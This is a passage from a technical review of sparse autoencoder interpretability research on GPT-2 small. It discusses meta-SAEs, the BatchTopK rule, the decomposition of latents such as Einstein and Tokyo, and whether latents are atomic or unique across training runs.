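A combined dictionary can therefore beat a single one without relying on a higher L0. It is less clear whether this applies to Frankenstein SAEs. Their latents come from separately trained SAEs, as in bagging, which did worse than the single SAE on two of the three models. But a Frankenstein SAE leaves out near-duplicates and has a retrained decoder, both of which should help.

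Gadgil and colleagues also tested interpretability directly, using an automated score based on a language model's explanations of the latents. The boosted latents scored higher than those of the single SAE on GELU-1L (0.86 against 0.71) and about the same on the other two models. They also scored at least as well as the latents of one of the small SAEs alone, although the combined L0 was much higher. This supports Bussmann and Leask's view that the total L0 of a combined dictionary doesn't reliably indicate how interpretable its latents are. But the score is calculated for each latent separately, and someone who wants to explain what the model represents at a particular token still has to interpret roughly 110 latents instead of 44.

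Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give a reason to distrust the frontier as well. They built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 are present on average, and compared two SAEs limited to five active latents per input. The SAE whose latents matched the true features had an MSE of 4.88. The SAE that learned its latents in training reached 2.73 by mixing features that tend to occur together, so choosing between the two by MSE at equal L0 would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

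However, their results also suggest that L0 is more than a proxy. In the same experiments, training with too low an L0 corrupted every latent, while training with too high an L0 corrupted some but left many correct. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the latents were most useful for detecting known concepts at an L0 of around 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The figure of 200 may not apply to Bloom's SAEs, which control sparsity differently and were trained on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model.

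If the SAEs in the width series are too sparse, the higher L0 of a Frankenstein SAE probably doesn't repair their latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, many latents remained wrong. Lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features. The latents in a Frankenstein SAE all come from SAEs with an L0 of 35 to 44, and their encoders are not changed, so any mixing of features that the encoders learned would carry over, however many latents the combined dictionary activates.

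## How does a meta-SAE break a latent into parts?

Stitching can link a latent in a wide SAE to at most two latents in a narrower SAE that are at right angles to each other, so it would not reveal a latent that mixes six properties. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) introduced the meta-SAE to find such mixtures. A meta-SAE is trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. Leask and colleagues (2025) used the same method.

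### Decoder directions as training data

The researchers trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of GPT2-49152. Each direction is a vector of 768 numbers, like an activation, so an SAE can process it in the same way. These directions are the whole training set, so training the meta-SAE uses no text and doesn't require running GPT-2 small.

The meta-SAE has its own encoder and decoder. For a decoder direction $d$, it computes

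$$m(d) = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(V_{\text{enc}}\, d + c_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{d} = V_{\text{dec}}\, m(d) + c_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $V_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions of the meta-latents, and $m(d)$ gives the strength of each meta-latent in $d$. BatchTopK sets all but the largest of these strengths to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $d$ and $\hat{d}$, plus a term that pushes dead meta-latents to activate, much as ghost gradients did in Bloom's SAEs.

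The meta-dictionary has 2,304 entries to describe 49,152 latents, or about 5 percent as many entries as latents. It needs to be small because a meta-SAE with one entry per latent could copy every latent. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), which trains a meta-SAE alongside an ordinary SAE to discourage decomposable latents, explains that a much smaller dictionary cannot memorise individual directions and must find ones that many latents share. About four meta-latents are active per latent, so the average meta-latent contributes to about 85 latents.

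Meta-SAE training weights every latent equally, however rarely it fires on text. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that a meta-SAE should therefore have coarser entries than an ordinary SAE of the same size for concepts that are common in text, and finer entries for rare concepts that still have latents. One of the post's authors found this plausible and also expected meta-SAEs to favour features that split a lot, since these help reconstruct many latents. For example, the ten weekday latents in GPT2-98304 would give "weekday" ten times the weight of a concept with a single latent, even if both were equally common in text.

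The training length differs between the two published accounts. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues give 2,000 batches of 16,384 directions, or about 667 passes through the data. Leask and colleagues give 2,000 passes in batches of 4,096, which is three times as many passes and twelve times as many updates. Both publications break the Einstein latent into the same six parts, so they may describe the same meta-SAE, with batches and passes mixed up in one account. But the batch sizes also differ, so there may have been two training runs.

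Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues chose the meta-SAE's settings after limited experiments, based on how well it reconstructed the directions and how interpretable its entries were. The average of four parts per latent is one of these settings, so it isn't evidence that latents in GPT2-49152 naturally have about four parts.

### Why BatchTopK suits the task

The researchers expected most latents to have only a few parts, but not all the same number. The older TopK rule keeps the $k$ strongest entries for every input, so with $k = 4$ it would give every latent exactly four parts. The number can vary in Bloom's SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, and in JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent stays off below its own learned threshold. But Leask and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that both types perform poorly with so few active entries, and that reaching a given average number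 of them takes trial and error.

BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ strengths per input, but the number can vary between inputs. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* describes a rule that keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ inputs and sets the rest to zero. With a batch of 4,096 latents and $k = 4$, it keeps 16,384 of about 9.4 million strengths.

Suppose a batch contains two latents and $k$ is 2. The first latent has candidate parts with strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, and the second has parts with strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. TopK keeps the two strongest parts of each latent, including the first latent's weak 0.1 part. BatchTopK keeps the four strongest parts across the batch, so the first latent gets one part and the second gets three.

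Activations with larger norms tend to produce larger strengths, so they can take up more of the batch's quota. The decoder directions of Bloom's SAEs all have length one, so none of them has this advantage.

If researchers used the same rule after training, a latent's parts would depend on which other latents were in the batch. They therefore replace it with a fixed threshold:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{smallest positive strength that BatchTopK keeps in a batch}\big]$$

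Any strength below $\theta$ becomes zero, so that part does not appear in the decomposition. The lowest strength in the published decompositions is 0.18, so $\theta$ is probably not far below that. The omitted parts would contribute little, since even a part with a strength of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 percent of a latent's squared length if the parts are at right angles.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the BatchTopK rule on ordinary SAEs for the layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small. The rule generally gave better reconstructions than TopK and JumpReLU. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80, with very few on the start-of-passage token. Because these tests used averages of 16, 32 and 64 active latents, they support letting the number vary in general, but are less direct evidence about decoder directions with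 four parts.

### How much the parts explain

After training, the meta-SAE explained 55.47 percent of the variance of the decoder directions, according to Leask and colleagues. The usual formula for this share is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|d_i - \bar{d}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of all the decoder directions. A score of 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction, and always predicting the mean would score 0.

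The best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would capture only about 5 percent of the squared length of another random direction. A dictionary fitted to random directions would do somewhat better, but the meta-SAE's 55 percent is still far more than one would expect from unrelated latents, so the decoder directions of GPT2-49152 share a lot of structure.

The meta-SAE leaves nearly half the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. If those directions average out to roughly zero and the strengths are close to the best possible, a typical reconstruction has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the original latent. That is barely above the 0.7 threshold used in stitching to count two latents as counterparts.

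The score also depends on the meta-SAE's settings. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also reports 55 percent, using about four active meta-latents per latent on a different SAE, but its meta-dictionary was a quarter of the SAE's width instead of a twentieth. Because the meta-SAE for GPT2-49152 was trained on all 49,152 directions, its score does not measure how well its meta-latents would describe latents outside the training set.

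### The Einstein latent

The researchers' main example is a latent in GPT2-49152 that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues list six meta-latents for it, with their strengths. The last column is a rough calculation of how much of the latent's squared length each part would carry if all six were at right angles:

| Meta-latent | Strength | Share of squared length (rough calculation) |
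|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 9.6% |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 9.0% |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| German names, locations and words | 0.21 | 4.4% |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Total | | about 37% |

The strengths describe how much of each part the Einstein latent adds to the reconstruction. When its activation is 10, it adds about 3.1 units along the science direction and 2.1 along the German one. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty favours this mixture because Einstein always has these properties, as in absorption. The capital E part closely resembles the "starts with S" component in the latent for "short".

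Each meta-latent's label is based on the latents it fires on. For example, the astronomy meta-latent fires on latents for galaxies, planets, black holes, astronauts and Star Wars. In the paper, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activate it. It was then given the explanations and top examples of all the latents that share a meta-latent, and described what they have in common. People summarised the results. A wrong explanation of a latent can therefore lead to a wrong label for a meta-latent.

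Under the right-angle assumption, the listed parts would account for only 37 percent of the latent's squared length. The remaining 63 percent would be a vector of length 0.79, more than twice as long as the strongest part. The paper's abstract mentions only "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which together would account for 23 percent.

The 37 percent is only an estimate, because the parts probably overlap. Science, astronomy and electricity, for example, are likely to have similar directions. If the average cosine similarity between the six parts were 0.1, and each part's strength were chosen to give the best fit, the six would together account for about 55 percent. The calculation also assumes that the meta-latents' directions have length one and leaves out the meta-SAE's decoder bias.

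Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is lossy. They suggest that the remainder may represent something unique to Einstein or may itself divide into parts. The physics in the list covers electricity and energy but not relativity or quantum mechanics, Einstein's main fields. The researchers point out that these are rarer concepts, and a dictionary of 2,304 entries has little room for them.

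### Rugby, Android and less tidy cases

A latent for rugby breaks into five meta-latents: sports activities, sports leagues, activities or processes in general, Ireland, and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system breaks into three: mobile phones, operating systems, and cities in California. The California meta-latent may reflect the location of Google, which develops Android, though this is a guess.

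Some parts name a broader category, such as sport for rugby and operating system for Android. Others, such as Ireland and California, are associations, and the initial letter is a property of the word "rugby" rather than the game. A "part" of a latent is therefore a direction that it shares with other latents, and it need not belong to the concept's definition. The decomposition does not show whether GPT-2 small itself uses these parts.

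Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues describe their examples as slightly cherry-picked, yet even among these, one is less clear. A latent for phrases about democratic principles and social equality has four meta-latents. Two of them, "cultural identity and politics" and "regulatory and policy related themes", fit well enough. The other two, "themes of personal development" and "conjunctions of phrases related to emotions", have no obvious connection to democracy. Someone who had only the four labels would probably not guess what the latent responds to.

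The post also gives decompositions of latents picked at random. One fires on "parted", as in "parted ways" or "parted company". Its strongest meta-latent, at 0.35, is for words about ending or stopping. The others are for phrases such as "square off" and "iron out" (0.27), words such as "part" and "piece" (0.27), crossings or boundaries (0.23) and collaborations (0.18). These mostly make sense, although the link to "piece" seems to come more from the word "parted" itself than from its meaning in these phrases. By the same rough calculation as for Einstein, the five parts would carry 35 percent of the squared length. However, the post gives the same five strengths for another latent, which fires on phrases such as "sheet of" and "wall of", so one of the lists is probably a copying error.

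Some meta-latents have no clear meaning. The most frequent one fires on 2 percent of the latents, or nearly 1,000, which is more than ten times the average. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain poorly. When this meta-latent appears in a decomposition, it improves the reconstruction, but a reader learns nothing about the latent from it.

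### One meta-SAE for all eight widths

The same post describes a second meta-SAE, trained on the combined 195,840 decoder directions of all eight SAEs in the width series, half of them from GPT2-98304. Because every width shares one set of meta-latents, the researchers could compare a broad latent with the finer latents it splits into.

Their example is a latent in GPT2-24576 that fires on the word "talk". Only one meta-latent is active for it, which represents talking and speaking. In GPT2-49152, it splits into seven latents by the post's count, meaning that seven latents there have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it. The post lists only six of them:

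| Latent in GPT2-49152 | Meta-latents in addition to "talking/speaking" |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | Imperative verbs at the start of a sentence |
| "talk" in the future, as in "let's talk about" | "let's" and "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | None |
| "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs as participial adjectives; profane language |
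| "talking" and "chatting" | Conversation, discussion or interview |

All six latents keep the original meta-latent. Five add one or two more, and the sixth adds none. Most of the additions make sense, such as the one for imperatives when "talk" begins a sentence. The exception is the meta-latent for profane language, which has no obvious connection to "talking point". For these five latents, splitting looks like composition, as in the "blue square" example, with a grammatical role or a context added to a shared core.

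All six finer latents keep the "talking/speaking" meta-latent, but this is weak evidence because the researchers selected them for their similarity to the broad latent. If the broad latent points almost exactly in the "talking/speaking" direction, any latent with a similarity above 0.7 to it must also have a large component in that direction, so the meta-latent would almost certainly be active. The meta-latents they add are better evidence, because the selection does not determine which ones appear.

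The single meta-latent of the broad "talk" latent may also result from how the researchers built the training set. Latents from narrower SAEs activate fewer meta-latents on average, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suspect that repetition explains much of this pattern. These latents often have close counterparts in the wider SAEs, so nearly the same direction appears several times in the combined training set. If a direction appears five times, an error in reconstructing it counts five times, so giving it its own meta-latent reduces the training loss more. The lower average is therefore not good evidence that latents from narrower SAEs are closer to being atomic.

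If the second meta-SAE also used BatchTopK, the fixed average number of parts per latent would exaggerate the difference between widths. Any part that the meta-SAE does not use for a repeated latent can go to another latent in the batch, so using fewer parts for the narrow SAEs' latents would mean using more for the others.

Running the "talk" direction from GPT2-24576 through the first meta-SAE would reduce the bias, because that meta-SAE was trained on a single width and its training data did not repeat the same latent across widths. Some bias would remain, because GPT2-49152 has several latents for forms of "talk", and their shared direction would still count several times in the training.

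## Does a sparse decomposition show that a latent is not atomic?

From decompositions like those of the Einstein and rugby latents, Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide SAEs are often not atomic. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. A few meta-latents add up to roughly the latent's decoder direction.
2. Each of these meta-latents has a meaning of its own.
3. If a direction is roughly the sum of a few meaningful directions, they are its parts.
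4. So the latent is not atomic.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which the published argument leaves implicit. Leask and colleagues define canonical units as building blocks of a language model's computation, so the conclusion has to be about the model. Meta-SAE training never runs the model, so it can show only that latents share directions, not whether those directions play separate roles in GPT-2 small's computation.

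Step 1 holds only loosely, since the meta-SAE explains only 55 percent of the variance of the decoder directions. The argument can still work, because a latent with even one real part is divisible, whatever the remainder is. But the unexplained variance does count against the stronger idea that the Einstein latent consists only of science, fame, Germany and the other listed parts.

### Do the parts have meanings?

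Leask and colleagues tested step 2 with a multiple-choice task. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted them best. One described the correct latent, and the other four described random latents from the same SAE. On a random sample of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. If it picked at random from all five whenever it couldn't identify the latent, it identified about two thirds of them.

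This test is easy because the wrong options are random. If they concern web addresses, cooking, football and commas, someone who knows only that one part is about science can pick out the Einstein latent, even if every other label is wrong. The score is therefore good evidence that most latents have at least one informative part, but not that the whole list is right. Drawing the wrong options from similar latents, such as the one for Edison, would make the test much stricter.

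The descriptions also aren't independent of the answers, because each meta-latent's description draws on all the latents that share it, including the one in the question. A single latent usually has little influence on the description, but it could have a lot when few latents share the meta-latent.

We would learn little about the model even from a perfect score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Presumably this is because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the text, so an SAE can pick up those words' meanings. A readable label may therefore describe the text rather than a unit of the model.

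Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did something similar with the SAE itself. They started the decoder directions at random and kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or more during training. On Gemma 2 2B, the latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after ordinary training. The directions were not wholly random, since this limit lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees. But if directions restricted this way can score almost as well, the score is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right ones.

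The artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues are also relevant to step 1. They generated activations from 3,200 known features and trained SAEs with the correct width and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The meta-SAE uses the same BatchTopK rule and explains less variance, so we can't conclude from its fit alone that its directions are the true components. Its task may be easier, though, because it has three dictionary entries per dimension instead of 32.

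### Narrower SAEs contain similar directions

A better reason to take the meta-latents seriously is that ordinary training finds similar directions. Many meta-latents have no close counterpart in GPT2-49152, the SAE they decompose, but do have one in GPT2-3072, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues list the latents closest to the Einstein latent in both SAEs:

| Closest in GPT2-3072 | Cosine | Closest in GPT2-49152 | Cosine |
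|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 | "physics" | 0.50 |
| Science and scientists | 0.39 | Famous scientists and philosophers | 0.49 |
| Prominent figures | 0.37 | "astronomer" | 0.47 |
| Germany or Germans | 0.31 | Edison | 0.47 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.30 | Famous writers and philosophers | 0.45 |
| WikiLeaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 | "scientist" | 0.43 |

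The first five latents from GPT2-3072 closely resemble the meta-SAE's list of parts. The latents from GPT2-49152 are more specific, and some, such as Edison, are the same kind of thing as Einstein.

The researchers tested the resemblance across the whole dictionary by replacing every decoder direction of the meta-SAE with the most similar one from four SAEs, GPT2-768 to GPT2-6144. After they retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the latents only slightly worse than before. Close matches were easier to find because there were 11,520 directions to choose from for 2,304 places, but the result still shows that the meta-latents do not arise only from training on decoder directions.

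Leask and colleagues take this as evidence that wide latents are composed of latents from narrower SAEs. But it could also arise because a small dictionary must cover many directions with few entries, whether it is trained on activations or on the latents of a wide SAE. Both kinds of training may therefore produce similar averages of related directions, and these averages need not be components of the wide latents.

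Because the decompositions are so lossy, the composition view is compatible with the stitching results, in which wide SAEs supplied information that narrow ones lacked. Narrow directions can account for about half of a typical wide latent, and the other half is new.

The choice of method still affects which latents appear related. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues drew a graph that links two latents of GPT2-49152 if they share a meta-latent. A second graph linked two latents if both were similar enough to the same latent of GPT2-3072, with the threshold set so that both graphs had the same number of links. Only 28.92 percent of the links were the same, though unrelated graphs of this size would share at most about 8 percent, given that no meta-latent is active on more than 2 percent of latents.

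Some of the disagreement probably comes from the linking rules. The meta-SAE selects a few parts that work well together, so a second science direction is less useful once one is included. The similarity threshold is applied to each latent of GPT2-3072 separately, so it can include several that overlap. Fitting each wide latent as a sparse sum of directions from GPT2-3072 would make the comparison fairer, and one of the post's authors expected many of the results to look similar under that method. A second meta-SAE with another random seed would show how much two runs of the same method disagree. Until then, the 28.92 percent is a reason not to treat any one list of parts as the only correct one.

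### Turning Tokyo into Paris

An experiment on the model's predictions can provide evidence that is not available from decoder directions. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues used a simplified version of RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing others. They chose Paris, Tokyo and Cairo because these cities' names and attributes are all single tokens. GPT-2 small is poor at producing the answers, so they compared the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) it assigned to each candidate answer.

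Tokyo and Paris each have their own latent in GPT2-49152. In the simpler edit, at every token, the researchers set the Tokyo latent to zero and held the Paris latent at the strength it has on text about Paris. The finer edit used the meta-latents. The Tokyo latent has four: city references, names starting with T, references to Japan, and suffixes that begin with "i" and end in "o". The Paris latent also has the city meta-latent, along with ones for "-us" substrings, French cities and regions, features of Romance-language words, and capital cities. For the finer edit, the researchers rebuilt the Tokyo direction without its city, T and Japan parts, added the Romance-language part from the Paris latent, and normalised the result.

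| Fact about Tokyo | Answer | Unedited | Whole latents swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | −11.15 | −19.30 | −12.29 |
| | France | −16.93 | −9.99 | −13.27 |
| | Egypt | −21.71 | −17.69 | −19.02 |
| Language | Japanese | −9.56 | −14.14 | −12.21 |
| | French | −16.40 | −9.86 | −10.87 |
| | Arabic | −16.50 | −13.13 | −13.95 |
| Continent | Asia | −12.41 | −14.61 | −13.14 |
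| | Europe | −14.85 | −13.31 | −14.38 |
| | Africa | −17.02 | −13.96 | −15.98 |
| Currency | Yen | −11.20 | −13.24 | −13.27 |
| | Euro | −14.97 | −12.35 | −11.50 |
| | Pound | −15.48 | −13.00 | −13.86 |

Swapping the whole latents gave Tokyo all four attributes of Paris. With the finer edit, French and the euro scored higher than Japanese and the yen, but Japan and Asia still scored higher than France and Europe.

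However, Japan went from being 326 times as likely as France before the edit to only 2.7 times as likely after it. The effect can be measured by comparing the log-probabilities of the Paris and Tokyo answers, with the full swap as 100 percent. On this scale, the finer edit was selective but still affected geography. It moved country and continent by 32 percent each, language by 74 percent and currency by 119 percent.

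The finer edit used meta-latents to change the language and currency but not the country. A weaker version of the full swap, which would mix the two city latents, would probably not have done this. If each attribute moved in proportion to the strength of the swap, the country would change first, at 38 percent of full strength, followed by language at 62 percent, continent at 65 percent and currency at 81 percent.

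### Why the edits are hard to interpret

The finer edit removed three of Tokyo's four original parts, those for city, references to Japan and T, and left only the suffix part. Japan still remained the most likely country. If the decomposition were a list of the information the model has about Tokyo, the country should have been the first prediction to change.

One likely reason is that much of the information about Tokyo lies outside the Tokyo latent. The prompt still contains the word, and other latents and the SAE's reconstruction error can carry associations with Japan. In a larger experiment on GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, found that knowledge about a city starts to leave the city's token after layer 7. The SAEs in the width series read the residual stream at that point, so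 some of the information about Tokyo may already have moved to later tokens in a form that the Tokyo latent doesn't capture.

Another edit removed the same three Tokyo parts but added the "-us" part of Paris. It changed the country to France, the language to French and the currency to the euro, but left the continent as Asia. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues considered whether "-us" might distinguish Paris from other major capitals, but found this explanation unsatisfactory. Vilnius and Damascus also have the ending. Either the label is wrong or the direction has effects that the label doesn't describe.

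Other labels also change. The list of parts describes one meta-latent as "French city names and regions", but the explanation for why it moves Tokyo to Europe describes it as covering European cities and countries. The broader description fits the result better, but a label adjusted after the result can't count as a successful prediction.

The search for these edits also weakens the evidence. The researchers tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, which gives 256 combinations if each of Tokyo's four can be kept or removed and each of the four unique to Paris can be added or left out. These produced only four of the 15 possible patterns of change: currency alone, currency and language, everything except the continent, and everything. With so many attempts, arbitrary directions might also have produced a partly selective edit.

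Larger versions of the city test add to this worry. On Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points did as well on RAVEL as fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72). Even SAEs with frozen random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Each test used training to choose which latents to edit from a dictionary of about 74,000, a much larger choice than the 256 combinations for Tokyo. Still, a successful edit shows that the chosen directions can influence the right answers, not that they are the model's own units.

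Chaudhary and Geiger provide better evidence that GPT-2 small's representation of a city has separable parts. For 40 cities, they tried to change the city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse, by copying part of the activation from another city's prompt. Their score averages the accuracy on the two facts. At layer 5, editing individual neurons scored about 73, Bloom's earlier SAE scored 62 to 64, and a supervised method that learns directions from examples scored 94 to 96.

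The neuron score is less impressive than it looks, because the method came close to copying all the neurons or none. It copied 88 percent of them to change the country and only 12 percent to change the continent. It got the country right almost every time and the continent only about half the time. The supervised directions got both facts right more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-2 small therefore has directions that control country and continent separately, at least for these cities, which appeared in both training and test pairs.

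This supports the conclusion that a latent for a whole city is not atomic. The directions came from examples of the desired behaviour, whereas the meta-SAE's came from patterns among latents. It is not yet known whether the meta-latents for Tokyo and Paris line up with these directions, but a direct comparison could show this.

### Compression, resemblance and parthood

One commenter on the 2024 post objected that a lossy meta-SAE might work even on an ideal dictionary, if it could save space by describing rare properties badly. A co-author replied that the features in an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was unsure whether such a dictionary is possible or even desirable.

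The reply depends on atomic features having unrelated directions, and they might not. Suppose a model has $n$ atomic features and every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of $c$. Their shared average direction then accounts for

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}$$

of the squared length of each. With ten features and a similarity of 0.5, this is 55 percent, the same share of variance that the real meta-SAE explains with about four parts per latent. A model might place related features close together simply because they predict similar next words. The average would then look like a meaningful part, such as "weekday", even if the model only ever used the ten features separately.

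It's also unclear how much compression would count as evidence. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a meta-SAE explains 55 percent of the variance of ordinary SAEs' decoder directions, and still explains 42 percent for comparable Matryoshka SAEs, whose training method is meant to keep broad and specific latents apart. Levinson penalised latents that a meta-SAE could easily reconstruct, and found that too strong a penalty raised the reconstruction error by 13 to 20 percent and made latents co-occur slightly more. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data. Being easy to decompose is therefore not always a fault, and Levinson grants that Einstein may deserve its own latent.

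A latent can also resemble another without being part of it. The Edison latent has a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the Einstein latent, higher than that of any latent in GPT2-3072, but Edison is not a part of Einstein. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two latents is part of the other. In the meta-SAE, "German" is the part of "Einstein" because the small dictionary favours directions that many latents share. The geometry alone doesn't show whether the same is true in the model.

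Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues discuss this problem using two philosophical views of concepts from Laurence and Margolis. On the containment view, a complex concept has simpler concepts as parts, as "bachelor" might contain "unmarried" and "man". On the inferential view, concepts are connected by the inferences people tend to draw. Someone who thinks of Einstein tends to think of physics, and someone who thinks of physics may also think of Einstein, but neither concept has to be part of the other.

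The researchers lean towards the containment view when they say that some latents are more atomic than others, but they don't commit to either view. If the inferential view fits better, a latent belongs to a network of relations that can be circular, and a list of indivisible units would be the wrong thing to look for. In GPT-2 small, the Einstein latent adds some of the German direction to the residual stream whenever it fires. This isn't enough to show containment, since the latent also adds some of the Edison direction just because the Einstein and Edison directions overlap. The relevant test is whether later blocks respond to the German component as they would if it came from another source.

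An apparent part could also result from feature splitting in the original SAE, because concepts with many latents carry more weight in meta-SAE training. The commenter who noted that this training ignores how often latents fire suggested sampling them in proportion to their average activation on text. If the Einstein latent still had the same parts after this change, those parts would be less likely to result from how the wide SAE allocated its latents among concepts.

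The meta-latents may be compositions too. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. Meta-latents overlap less with one another than the latents of GPT2-49152 do, but the latents of GPT2-3072 also overlap less, so the smaller dictionary size seems to explain the difference. A latent made of complex parts is still divisible, so the case against atomicity stands, but the meta-latents are not candidates for a canonical list without further evidence.

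### Controls that could decide the matter

Step 3 needs a comparison with other ways of dividing the same latent. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, devised a suitable control for a related question, namely whether the effects of separate latents add up. They took the 16 most active latents on a prompt, removed different subsets of them and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Then they calculated how much of the variation a simple sum of separate effects fails to explain:

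$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_S[g(S)]}$$

Here $S$ is the subset of latents that remains, $g(S)$ is the measured behaviour, and $a(S)$ is a constant plus one fixed effect for each latent in $S$. A value of zero means the effects add up exactly.

The control puts the 16 contributions into a matrix $D$ and replaces it with $DQ$, where $Q$ is a random rotation that leaves their sum unchanged. The new contributions span the same space but divide the sum differently. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the effects of the real latents were closer to additive than those of the rotated versions. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, for example, the unexplained share was 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the rotated versions.

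The same control could test a meta-SAE. A researcher would split the Einstein latent's contribution among its meta-latents, keep the unexplained remainder fixed, and compare the resulting parts with random rotations of them. Since every rotation reconstructs the latent equally well, any advantage of the meta-latents would come from how the model responds to them. If the rotated parts worked just as well, there would be no reason to call the meta-latents the latent's real parts.

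Additivity alone might not be enough, because small changes to an activation tend to have nearly proportional effects, which add up however the latent is divided. Ma and colleagues found that halving the contributions they removed usually made the effects more additive, and a single meta-latent supplies only a fraction of one latent. The test should therefore also check for selectivity. Removing the German part should affect predictions about Germany more than predictions about science, and removing the science part should do the opposite.

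The city experiment needs its own controls. Rebuilding the Tokyo latent from all its meta-latents, unchanged, would measure the effect of losing the part they don't capture. Removing the three Tokyo parts without adding anything would show how much the Romance-language part contributes. Researchers should also run the same search over combinations using random directions of the same length. They could edit only the city's token, so that the Paris direction can't directly raise the probability of "France" at the end of the prompt.

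Most importantly, researchers should choose the parts by their labels before seeing the results, and test them on many cities they did not use to make that choice. If removing "references to Japan" then reliably weakened Japan as the answer for Osaka and Kyoto, and removing random directions did not, it would be reasonable to say that those city latents contain a part that GPT-2 small uses.

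## Do other training runs and other models give the same result?

Stitching tests completeness and meta-SAEs test atomicity, but neither tests uniqueness. Bloom's eight SAEs of different widths can't test it on their own either, because they were all trained with the same random seed, which sets an SAE's random starting weights.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the entries. A canonical list has to meet a stricter condition, because every run of one training method might agree on a dictionary while another method finds a different one that works just as well.

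### Same width, different seeds

Leask and colleagues report that among GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents each, trained from different seeds, 94 percent of latents have a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.7) in another SAE. In the separate width series, only 57 percent of the latents in GPT2-1536 (879 of 1,536) have a match in GPT2-768 by the same threshold.

Changing the seed leaves about 6 percent of latents unmatched, which gives a rough idea of how much of the difference between widths is due to chance. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents leaves 43 percent unmatched, so most of the novel latents in GPT2-1536 are probably due to its width. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because GPT2-768 has half as many latents as GPT2-1536. If each narrow latent could be used only once, at most 50 percent of the wide latents could have a match. The share reaches 57 percent because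 several wide latents can match the same narrow one.

The same-width result covers only one width. The matches can also be loose, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 share only about half their squared length. Leask and colleagues don't report whether inserting the unmatched 6 percent into the other SAE lowers its error. If it does, what an SAE leaves out depends partly on its seed.

### Why other studies find less agreement

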